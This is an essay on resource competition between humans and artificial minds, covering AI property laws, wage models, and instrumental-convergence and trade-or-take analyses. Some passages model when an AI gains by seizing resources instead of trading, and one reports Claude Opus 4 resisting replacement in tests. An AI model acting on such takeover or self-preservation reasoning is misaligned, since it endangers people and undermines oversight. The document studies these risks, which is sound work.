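These laws add little in the short run, since AI systems had no such rights anyway. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises them because none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. But a later legislature can repeal them, and a court could strike one down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's. These four state laws, the oldest from 2022, therefore may not settle who can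 own property in 2126.

There may already be a way around the new laws. Companies are legal persons that can own property and outlive their founders, and some American states allow trusts to last forever. AI Frontiers points out that the laws don't address whether a company can be run by something that is not a person, so it might be possible to set up a company run by AI agents. The shareholders would still own it, and they could sell it or demand the profits. But if they left the money in, the company would behave like the patient saver, with an artificial mind controlling a fortune that legally belonged to humans.

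Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems should own property directly. AI Frontiers considers a ban premature, because an AI agent with its own assets would have something to lose, and courts could punish it by taking its money or access to compute. It also accepts that the same right could help a rogue AI gain wealth and political power. A narrower law could bar AI systems from bank accounts or the stock market without deciding whether they may own other property.

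### Patience and early conflict

A long-lived mind might be less inclined to start a conflict. If its wealth or ability is growing faster than everyone else's, its position improves every year, and an early attack would risk those future gains.

Suppose a mind willing to take resources by force would have a 10 percent chance of succeeding today and a 50 percent chance in ten years. An unlimited lifespan would give it a reason to wait, which it would lack if it expected to be deleted soon.

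- **It has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year.** Its chance of lasting ten years is 60 percent, so waiting gives it a 30 percent chance of success. It should wait.
- **It has a 50 percent chance of surviving each year.** Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.1 percent, so waiting gives it a 0.05 percent chance of success. If it cares about nothing else, it should act now.

There is some evidence that the prospect of replacement can affect an AI model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes misbehaved when the test left it no other option. These results don't show that the model would do the same in real use, but they are one of Anthropic's reasons for preserving old models.

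Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers could also save the states of early AIs and compensate them later for safety restrictions. An AI that believed this promise would have something to wait for.

Patience may only postpone a conflict. Bostrom and Shulman think societies competing for resources in space may be more likely to race to grow than to launch an immediate attack that would use up a lot of resources. But they think that once one side dominates, coercion takes few resources and becomes more attractive. We could therefore infer little from a quiet first few decades about what happens after the balance of power changes.

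A digital mind might think a thousand times faster than a human. If it also experienced a thousand years for every calendar year, a return of 5 percent a year would feel to it like 0.005 percent a year, and waiting until 2126 would feel like waiting 100,000 years. Such a mind might be unwilling to wait, even though its unlimited lifespan would allow it to.

### Moral claims to resources

Humans might also give artificial minds resources because they think these minds deserve them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", far better than humans at turning resources into well-being.

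A short life can strengthen the claim. If a mind could live for centuries and its owner erases it after a few months to free the hardware, it loses much more than most humans lose by dying. Digital minds could also need far fewer resources. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that would keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, providing 120 months of life instead of one. Designers might also create minds that feel much more pleasure than we do, or whose wishes are very easy to satisfy.

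The argument resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster" thought experiment. The monster gains so much from everything it consumes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism would have us give up everything and that many other ethical theories would not, but they think common principles of equal treatment are enough to cause problems.

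Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on a basic income for a million people, who get $10,000 each. If nine million digital minds gain the same right, everyone gets $1,000. No human can live on that, but a digital mind that costs $500 a year to run can, with $500 left to help pay for a copy. To protect its human citizens, the government would have to favour them or restrict copying. Equal voting rights would also give the digital minds a majority, and therefore control over taxes and property law.

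Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. By utilitarian standards, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. The two think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

Whether that is generous depends on what there is to divide. A share of 0.01 percent of the sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But 0.01 percent of the Earth's land would give all of humanity about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Connecticut. The compromise could work for a civilisation that has spread through the solar system, but it would be a disaster for one still on Earth. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say there is also a weaker case for letting present-day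 humanity control something like 10 percent. Even 10 percent of the land is less than a third of what we now use for farming.

They raise several objections to their own proposal. The practical one is that humans would have to keep their share while surrounded by faster and more numerous minds. To solve this, they suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement.

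That raises the question of whether it is wrong to design a mind to consent to how it is treated. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences. Their reply seems only partly convincing, since it would also excuse an owner who designed minds to enjoy being exploited. In the later paper, they acknowledge that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard.

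Another objection is that reserving anything for humans is unfair to minds with equal or greater needs. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether doing so would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They answer that we already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly and white rhinos. They also argue that limits on copying artificial minds would be fair if we would accept the same limits for humans. For example, we would surely regulate human reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

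We could avoid the problem by never creating such minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that we have reason not to create beings whose claims would outweigh ours. Shulman and Bostrom reply that if morality concerned only people who already exist, we would have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Their reply works against the strictest version of the view, but someone can care about future people and still choose not to create a competitor.

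The argument also depends on digital minds mattering morally. Many philosophers think this requires consciousness, and The Regulatory Review says that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Even a justified moral claim doesn't transfer any resources until someone with power acts on it, and voters may be slow to give up their land for minds they aren't sure exist.

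## Checking whether wages would still pay for a human life

Most people get food and housing by selling their work. Customers pay a plumber, so voters don't have to decide that the plumber deserves to eat. If machines pushed pay for human work low enough, someone with no savings or land could become unable to afford what they need, even though nobody took anything by force.

A subsistence wage is the lowest pay that keeps a worker alive. At the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, a single person who works 2,000 hours a year needs about 55 cents an hour. The test is whether market pay could fall below that level. People often ask instead whether there would still be jobs, but someone could find work at one cent an hour and still starve.

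### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if they are worse at making everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 20 designs or 4 meals, while a human can produce 1 design or 2 meals. The machine is better at both. But the machine gives up 5 designs for each meal it cooks, while the human gives up only half a design, so the human has the comparative advantage in cooking.

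If the human and the machine each work ten hours and divide the time equally between designs and meals, they produce 105 designs and 30 meals. If the human only cooks and the machine cooks for two and a half hours and designs for the rest, they produce 150 designs and the same 30 meals. The human can then trade 10 meals for 20 designs.

| | Human has | Machine's owner has |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 5 designs, 10 meals | 100 designs, 20 meals |
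| With trade | 20 designs, 10 meals | 130 designs, 20 meals |

Both sides gain, and the machine doesn't have to be bad at anything. It only has to have too few hours to do everything.

The same numbers limit the human's pay. The human cooks half as many meals an hour as the machine, so nobody will pay more for an hour of human cooking than for half an hour of machine time. If machine time rents for $60 an hour, the human can earn up to $30. If it rents for $1, the human can earn at most 50 cents, which is less than the 55 cents above. But cheap machine time would also make cooking cheap. At $1 an hour, cooking a meal costs 25 cents, so the human's 50 cents still pays for cooking two meals, as many as the human could have cooked in that hour.

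Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people who trade do at least as well as they would by working alone with the same kitchen and ingredients. But they might no longer be able to afford the kitchen and ingredients, which take land and energy that the machines' owners may want for something else.

### Why machines might leave work to humans

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day do everything better than we do. He argues that most people could still have good jobs, many of them similar to today's. In his example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 by acting as a doctor for an hour, and a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, it should be used for engineering, and the human should treat the patient.

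The argument holds only if AI faces a limit that humans don't, and Smith suggests that limit is compute. He doesn't think cheaper chips would remove it, because AI would make society richer, a richer society would want more from AI, and the price of AI's most valuable uses would rise.

Dror Poleg applies similar reasoning to energy in *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job*. He argues that nobody will spend energy on sorting email if a little more of it could decide who wins a battle or a financial trade. He goes further than the earlier argument by saying that humans would then take back tasks that software does now.

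Energy is a poor choice for this argument because humans need it too, and an efficient machine could use less of it per hour of work than a person does. People use energy whether or not they work, so it makes sense for them to do tasks like sorting email. But they have to pay for that energy out of their wages, and it would be extremely expensive in Poleg's scenario.

Smith recognises this problem. He says AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. He also thinks compute may stay scarce even without such laws, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. So far, the rising cost hasn't kept the supply of AI chips from growing quickly.

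More compute would change the doctor example. Once AI has done the most valuable engineering, extra compute earns less than $2,000 an hour, and eventually it becomes worth using for medical appointments. An appointment with the human is worth a fifth as much as one with the AI, so the human can charge at most $20 if the AI's appointment costs $100.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, answers this kind of optimism by saying that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough calories. Anyone can create a job by offering to work for almost nothing. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that comparative advantage does not predict how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

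I think Barnett is right about the principle. But Smith claims only that high wages are possible, and Barnett's reply doesn't rule that out. To choose between them, we need to know what happens to wages as the number of machines grows.

### How scarce land could lower wages

Barnett uses a standard equation for an economy's total output. With exponents chosen for illustration, it is

Y = A · L^0.6 · K^0.3 · T^0.1

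Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and T is land. The exponents are also shares of income, so workers receive 60 percent of output, owners of capital 30 percent and landowners 10 percent. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is 0.6 × Y / L. The rent on a unit of land is 0.1 × Y / T.

Assume that a machine can do exactly what a human worker does, so that L counts both. Then suppose that machines multiply labour by 1,000, that capital also grows 1,000-fold, and that technology and land stay the same:

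- Output grows by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 501.
- The wage changes by a factor of 501 / 1,000, so it falls by half.
- The rent of land rises about 501 times.

A worker who earned $30 an hour now earns $15. That is still far above subsistence if the worker spends it on things machines can make more of. But an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before.

| Labour multiplied by | Wage if capital keeps pace | Wage if capital doesn't grow | Land an hour's wage can rent |
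|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 40% | 1/10 |
| 100 | 63% | 16% | 1/100 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 6% | 1/1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 0.4% | 1/1,000,000 |

Eight billion artificial minds working around the clock would put in about ten times as many hours as the world's human workforce, so they belong in the first row. Reaching the later rows would require a much larger expansion of industry.

The third column describes a shortage of everything workers use. Barnett thinks this could happen early, because compute has been doubling every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. With 1,000 times the labour and no new capital, a $30 wage drops to $1.90 and a $2 wage to 13 cents. Wages would partly recover as capital caught up.

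Better technology can also raise wages. In the main example, doubling A brings the wage back to $30, which would take about 70 years if technology improved by 1 percent a year. The faster labour and capital grow, the faster technology has to improve to keep wages steady. If both grow by 10 percent a year, it has to improve by about 1 percent a year. If they double every year, as in Binder's analysis of an industrial explosion, it has to improve by about 7 percent a year. AI that does research might achieve that, but nobody has shown that it would.

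Better technology doesn't let workers rent more land, though, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. If we divide the wage by the rent, A and K cancel out and leave 6 × T / L, so the wage measured in land depends only on how many workers and machines share the land. The equation probably exaggerates this, because it fixes landowners' share of income at 10 percent. Inventions that save land, such as taller greenhouses, could reduce that share. If land proved hard to replace, the share would rise, and workers would do even worse than in the table.

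Barnett expects the scarcity of land and energy to eventually outweigh technological progress, because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor. When they fell below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarce, and pay recovered. Machines that fully replace humans would remove this floor, because the labour supply would keep growing as long as pay covered the machines' running costs.

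The argument about 30,000 years shows that progress must slow down eventually, but not that it will do so this century. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. If both guesses are right and wages stay above subsistence for the first 20 years, the chance that they fall below it in the next 80 is one half. These odds are Barnett's judgement, not a result of the equation, and they also reflect his views on regulation and on how many customers would prefer human workers.

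### What other models predict

Barnett's long-run result resembles Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population growth keeps pulling wages back to subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion about scarce land and warn of a "Malthusian destiny" if machines surpass human intelligence.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works out when humans would escape this. In his model, machines become ever more productive, and both human wages and the human population shrink towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

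- Machines have no property rights, and humans collect all the rent on land and other fixed factors.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into what humans consume.
- Machines depend on some good that only human labour can help produce.

The conditions about property and needs match two of the reasons for expecting a century without rivalry. The condition about human labour would fail if machines could do all human work.

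*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result by leaving out land. In its model, compute grows without limit and can eventually do any human task. Wages then converge to the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker.

This could mean high or low pay. At the prices in the section on copying, the hardware and electricity for a mind that needs 10^15 operations a second cost about 44 cents an hour, or $4.40 if it needs 10^16. But if such a mind could do a $30-an-hour job, employers would bid its rent up towards $30. As factories made more chips, the rent would fall and pull wages down with it.

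Restrepo proves that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose 1 percent of workers moved to an island and worked exactly as people did before AI, producing as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already have been producing and earning at least that much on the mainland.

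The proof fails if the islanders need land, because they would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. Restrepo accepts this but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand supplies of land and energy. His proof concerns workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. For example, pay in a profession drops at once when a breakthrough automates its last task.

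He also thinks that machines might never take over some work, such as live entertainment or hospitality, because the economy can grow without more of it. But such work would stay with humans because it paid too little to justify using compute, and wages would become a tiny part of the economy. If machines had 99 times as much compute as it would take to reproduce every human worker, wages could be at most 1 percent of output.

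*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) looks at how people and machines combine into firms, whereas economists usually treat labour as something a firm buys by the hour. Its example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators who help the others work together. Running one copy of the AI costs 1 unit, and a person who stays out of production gets 0.25 units.

| AI available | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
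|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as able as the average human | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than every human at coding and writing, but not at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but coders and writers lose 30 percent of their pay and coordinators lose 46 percent. Teams of people with complementary skills can outperform the AI, but copies of the AI increase the supply of what those teams sell. When the AI gets better at coding and writing, coordinators become the better-paid group, because good coordination makes a team of capable machines more productive.

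Imas and colleagues also show that job losses can be gradual or sudden. If AI slowly replaces people in firms that use both, employment falls smoothly. If humans work in separate firms, they may all keep their jobs until AI-only firms become slightly cheaper, and then lose them together. In one version of the example, the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero after a small improvement in how well AI agents coordinate. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, stress that these are not forecasts.

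Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume that AI replaces only some workers and that people still have to build it. Some groups of workers then gain and others lose, so an average wage would hide the losses.

| Model | Main assumption | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Machines replace all labour, land is fixed and technology eventually stalls | Fall below human subsistence in the long run |
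| Korinek | Humans and increasingly productive machines share fixed factors | Fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds |
| Restrepo | Only compute and human skill are scarce | Converge to the cost of replacement compute, with no fall in the total |
| Imas and colleagues | Firms choose their size and their mix of humans and AI | Fall in the main example, though changes in firms can raise some people's pay for a time |
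| Jackson and Kanik | AI replaces some workers and needs others to build it | Fall for workers whom AI replaces, rise for the rest |

Restrepo and the Malthusian models differ mostly on whether anything other than compute and skill is scarce. Because the amount of land is fixed, I think the Malthusian assumption is more realistic over a century, but it may not matter much until machines greatly outnumber human workers.

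### What happened to working horses

Pessimists often compare human workers to horses. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and about 25 million in 1920. By 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work, only about 3 million were left.

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, since they were even worse at everything else. Smith explains that they lost their jobs because they competed with other uses of scarce resources. Feed became cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land, and looking after horses took people's time. Although a horse could still do useful work, that work was worth less than the horse's upkeep.

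The number of horses rose before 1920 as railways spread across the country and created more work for them, carrying goods to and from the stations. An economist in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years of new machines and growing numbers of horses. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. This is good evidence that machines can raise wages when they do some of our tasks, but much weaker evidence about machines that do all of them.

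Horses differ from humans in ways that matter here:

- **They owned nothing.** A horse couldn't buy shares in a car company, but many people own homes, shares or pensions.
- **They couldn't vote.** Humans can elect governments that tax machines or limit their use of land.
- **They bought nothing.** Some people argue that companies will always need human customers. Korinek rejects this, because machines could produce solely for other machines.
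- **Their owners controlled their numbers.** People stopped breeding horses and slaughtered many of those they had. Low wages don't give anyone that power over humans.

Ownership and votes are the strongest reasons to expect a better outcome for us, and neither has anything to do with wages. Similarly, the United States now has roughly 7 million horses, more than twice as many as in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them rather than because they need the animals' labor.

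### What today's labour market can tell us

AI has so far had no big effect on overall employment or market structure, according to Imas and colleagues. They do see leaner startups, fewer layers of management, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. They attribute this to current AI agents coordinating poorly.

However, a better warning sign than job losses would be growing total output alongside falling pay for the workers AI can replace. In their own example, people lost up to 46 percent of their pay without anyone losing a job.

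Studies of people who use AI at work also seem to disagree. Some find that AI helps the least skilled workers most, and others that it replaces them and helps experts. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, suggest that the studies describe different kinds of AI. An assistant that only gives advice helps less knowledgeable workers solve problems they couldn't solve before, while an AI that works on its own can compete with them for the job. Someone who uses a study of chat assistants to predict the effects of autonomous agents may therefore predict the opposite of what happens.

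Even good wage data can't show what would happen after full automation. In the model by Korinek and Suh, as Smith summarises it, machines make human labour more valuable until they take over the last task. Human labour then becomes a poor substitute for machines, and wages drop suddenly. Rising wages could therefore precede either that drop or a much better outcome.

Wages may be more useful to watch alongside the prices of resources in fixed supply, such as land. In 2018, Korinek listed workers' falling share of income and the rising price of land in Silicon Valley as possible early signs of competition with machines. Both have other explanations, including strict planning rules and the high salaries of human programmers. The evidence would be stronger if land and energy became less affordable for ordinary workers in many places at once, and machines were the main new buyers.

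### Falling wages and falling living standards

A fall in wages doesn't have to make people poorer, since many retired people live well without wages. Barnett expects wages to fall but is fairly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity.

The production example shows how much would then depend on owning land. Suppose that output per worker starts at $100,000 a year, so the average worker earns $60,000 and the average worker's share of the land brings in $10,000 of rent. After labour and capital have grown 1,000-fold, the wage is $30,000 and the rent on that same land is $5 million. The land's owner is very rich, but someone who owns no land and used to rent a small plot for $1,000 a year would now have to pay $500,000.

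All human wages together would rent only 0.6 percent of the land, while farming now uses about a third of it, so many people couldn't pay for food out of their wages. The economy would still be rich enough to feed everyone many times over. All land rents together would be 10 percent of its output, so renting the third used for farming would take only 3.3 percent, which a government could raise by taxing land.

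Korinek and Stiglitz argue that, under plausible conditions, taxes could fund compensation for the losers without discouraging production. A land tax is a good candidate because it can't reduce the amount of land. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, the right tax depends on the goal. If the goal is to keep replaced workers at their old level of consumption, the tax rate on the workers who gain has to rise at first but can fall later, because a smaller share of their growing income is then enough. Giving everyone an equal share of the gains requires a rate that keeps rising as AI improves.

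People without property will get any of these payments only if they have enough political influence. Private savings offer some protection without that influence, but many people have very little saved and may have to sell what they own to get through the first years of low pay. If land and share prices then rise as they do in the example, those people will never be able to buy back what they sold.

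## Judging whether artificial minds would seek resources, and trade or take

Wages could fall and rents could rise even if machines wanted nothing, because their owners would still want resources. An artificial mind that gathered resources for its own ends would be a further rival, and human ownership might not restrain it. How likely this is depends on whether such a mind would seek resources at all, and whether it would then buy them or take them. Emotions, which people often focus on, don't settle either question. A machine that feels no greed may still need electricity to finish its work, and one that wants a lot of electricity may be willing to pay for it.

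### Intelligence without desires

Brooks expects it to take centuries to build a machine with a will of its own. He thinks programs can keep getting better at particular tasks without anyone coming close to building one.

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins argues from biology that a machine as intelligent as we are need not have our drives. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, which lets us predict, for example, what a bottle cap will do when we twist it. In humans, the neocortex, which makes up about three quarters of the brain, builds this model, while other parts are heavily involved in emotion and greed. Hawkins says an intelligent machine might sometimes refuse an order, as his car does when it detects a danger, but only because engineers had programmed it to. He doesn't expect it to invent purposes of its own and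 stop caring about ours.

Anderson (2015), in *AI Will Make Us Smart And Robots Afraid*, points out that human intelligence developed in social groups that rewarded manipulation and deceit. Machines have no such history. Climate models already forecast further into the future than we can, without having any desires.

These are good reasons not to expect machines to inherit human greed. But a climate model is only used to answer questions, while a company that sells an AI agent gives it a goal and some freedom in how to reach it. If the goal is to increase sales, the agent will look for ways to do that, whether or not it has anything like desires. Hawkins's argument is of little help in predicting what such an agent would do with that freedom.

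Hawkins is much more worried about self-replication. An engineered virus could kill a large part of humanity without any intelligence, and he thinks we should never build machines that copy themselves. He also thinks nobody will build a physical machine that can do this in the next 100 years, because a factory that built new factories would have to mine its own materials and find its own energy.

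That is one of the few reassurances that cover the whole century, but it is limited because Hawkins doesn't count a system as self-replicating if humans take part. Owners could order billions of artificial minds from ordinary factories with human staff, and those minds would use just as much electricity. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could copy itself in about a year is also for a whole network of mines, power stations and factories, which is easier to build than one factory that does everything.

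### Resources as a means to other goals

The best-known argument on the other side begins with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even this robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. The argument needs no evolved drives:

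1. The robot chooses whichever actions it expects to produce the most good chess.
2. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy books and tutors.
3. It therefore tries to get computing power and money.
4. Nothing in its goal counts the harm this does to other people.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, adds that such a system would rather get resources early, so that it could use them for longer and stop others from getting them first. Switching off a chess-playing robot would also stop it from playing, so it has a reason to protect itself. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists other instrumental goals that writers have proposed, including information, better thinking and keeping one's options open.

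Omohundro expects advanced systems to pursue their goals consistently because inconsistency is wasteful. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. A system able to improve itself would remove such inconsistencies. According to a standard theorem in economics, it would then act as if it were maximising the expected value of some score.

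However, a consistent goal need not be a limitless one. A robot whose only goal was to win one game and then stop would be consistent and would need very little. Bostrom answers that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had done so, and might use ever more resources recounting them. It would do this only if the small remaining doubt mattered to it. Designers could let it stop at 99 percent certainty, but they would also have to make sure it didn't use some extravagant method to get there.

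Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside the options its designers defined. A chess program searches only through chess moves, so more computing power wouldn't lead it to rob a bank. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, but it is much less reassuring for an agent that can browse the internet, write software and spend money, because its options include most of what a person can do at a computer.

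### A mathematical version of the argument

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a model. They divide the universe into n regions. Region i is in some state s_i, such as a forest, a city or a field of solar panels. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can choose. Some actions use resources up and others produce new ones. The agent scores the universe by its final state:

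U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

An agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Suppose humans live in region h and the agent is indifferent to it. Let u be the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without any resources from h. Suppose extracting resources from h eventually yields at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them, and that these resources would allow a score of v elsewhere. If v is greater than u, all of the agent's best strategies involve extracting resources from h.

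Caring a little about the region doesn't prevent this. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst scores that h itself could give the agent. The result still holds whenever

v > u + Δ

The proof compares two choices. If the agent leaves h alone, it can score at most u elsewhere, whereas if it extracts the resources, it scores v elsewhere and loses at most Δ in h.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent gets points for 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose the agent's own region is 000 and the human region is 101. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to change another, and ends with one point. If it burns all three human bits, it can change all three of its own and gets three points. Here u is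 1 and v is 3, so the agent is certain to extract something unless Δ is at least 2.

An agent that cared strongly about the human region would also interfere with it, changing almost every 0 there to a 1 or burning it for energy, even if the humans preferred the 0s.

The model assumes that the agent always finds and carries out the best possible strategy. Real systems rely on rules of thumb and limited knowledge, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model can't predict when such a system would start to behave this way. The model also assumes that extraction yields at least as many resources as it uses, which humans might be able to prevent. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines this and similar results critically. People most often misuse these results by reading "an agent that maximises a score would take resources" as "AI will take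 resources". Developers might not build maximisers, or might build ones that score human welfare correctly.

The model is more useful against the argument, made by both Schmidhuber and the physicist Frank Tipler, that machines will ignore us because there is so much more in space. However much there is elsewhere, an indifferent agent would leave the Earth alone only if it expected to use more resources taking what is here than it would gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or 2.8 kWh. If panels captured a fifth of that, a square kilometre would yield electricity worth about $56,000 a day at $0.10 per kWh, before the cost of the panels. An agent that already had asteroids could still want that electricity.

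### Competition between AIs

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks competition could produce the drives that Hawkins says machines lack. According to Gardels (2024), Hinton expects superintelligent systems to compete with one another. Those that grab the most resources would become the smartest, so the most aggressive would win. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton also compares the race between AI companies with the conflicts between bands of chimpanzees that shaped human nature. He expects the race to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

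Even a small advantage could matter if AIs multiply quickly. Suppose 1 percent of all AIs gather resources aggressively, and their number doubles every year while the number of other AIs grows by half. The aggressive AIs would become the majority in about 16 years. But if owners found and deleted a quarter of the aggressive ones every year, both groups would grow at the same rate.

The argument therefore depends on who decides which AIs get copied. In the wild nobody decides, and whatever leaves the most offspring spreads. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce, and have mostly produced ones that are friendlier to humans than wolves. The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses this kind of distinction between more and less Darwinian processes in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, where he rejects the claim that market competition will give AIs an instinct for dominance.

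Customers will prefer AIs that do as they are told, but a company may also prefer an AI that wins contracts or drives hard bargains, and may not look closely at how it does so. Breeders have produced aggressive guard dogs as well as friendly pets. The University of Oxford (2024) reports a more hopeful remark by Hinton, that digital intelligence should be less prone to war because it is immortal and does not evolve. Both remarks could be right if AIs have no violent past but could still acquire aggressive habits from future competition.

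### When trading pays better than taking

An agent that wants resources can often get them by offering something in return. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the model above, predicts that intelligent agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than force or other means would. We can write the condition as

T > pV − C

An agent can expect to gain more by taking than by trading when p exceeds (T + C) / V, where p is the chance that a seizure succeeds, T is what the agent gains from trade, V is what it would gain from a successful seizure, and C is what it would lose in the conflict, whether it wins or not.

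Suppose humans hold resources worth 100 to a machine. Trading with them brings it 4 a year, and it values each year at 90 percent of the year before, so all future trade is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. It would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it wins. If it has a 50 percent chance of winning, attacking is worth 50 − 20 = 30, so it trades. Attacking becomes the better choice when the chance of winning rises above 60 percent. At 80 percent, for example, attacking is worth 80 − 20 = 60.

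| Situation | Value of trade (T) | Cost of conflict (C) | Taking pays above this chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main example | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Humans are well defended | 40 | 50 | 90% |
| Each year there is a 50 percent chance that trade ends for good | 7 | 20 | 27% |
| The machine can make almost everything humans sell | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| The same, and conflict costs it little | 5 | 1 | 6% |

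Seizure may also be worth less than it seems, as conquerors have often found when a country's inhabitants would not cooperate. If half of the 100 came from the work of people who would stop cooperating, even certain victory would bring only 50 − 20 = 30, and trade would still be better.

This protection weakens as machines learn to do human work. Our wages fall, and so does T, because a machine has less to gain from trading with people whose work it can replace. Land and energy don't lose their value in the same way.

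Some writers expect intelligent agents to become ethical because cooperation is useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall as examples, and reply that this expectation is reasonable only while a machine is not much more powerful than the whole human race. The rows with low thresholds in the table describe machines that are much more powerful than that.

### Gans's jungle economy

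In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Gans examined a world in which property rights protect nobody. He adapted a model in which agents differ in strength and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. Human strengths run from 0 to 1, so an AI with a strength above 1 is stronger than any human. If it also always has a use for more resources, it ends up with all of them. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since in this version agents lose nothing by using force and the weak cannot form alliances.

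Gans then makes strength expensive. The AI begins with no strength and no resources, so it has to pay for each increase in strength out of what it has already taken. If f(s) is the wealth of a person of strength s and c(s) is the cost of reaching that strength, the AI chooses the strength y that gives it the most after costs:

(wealth of everyone weaker than y) − c(y)

It takes everything if each increase in strength always brings in more than it costs.

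In a simple example, ten people have 10 units of resources each. An AI can trick the first person without using any resources, and overpowering each of the others uses up 8 units. What it takes from each person is enough to overpower the next, so it takes all 100 units and has 28 left after using 72. If the steps instead use 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 units and so on, the sixth brings no gain, so the AI takes from five people and leaves the other five alone. We could therefore protect ourselves by making further gains in power require more resources, even if we couldn't stop the first ones. An alliance of all ten people would help even more, because the AI couldn't begin with the weakest.

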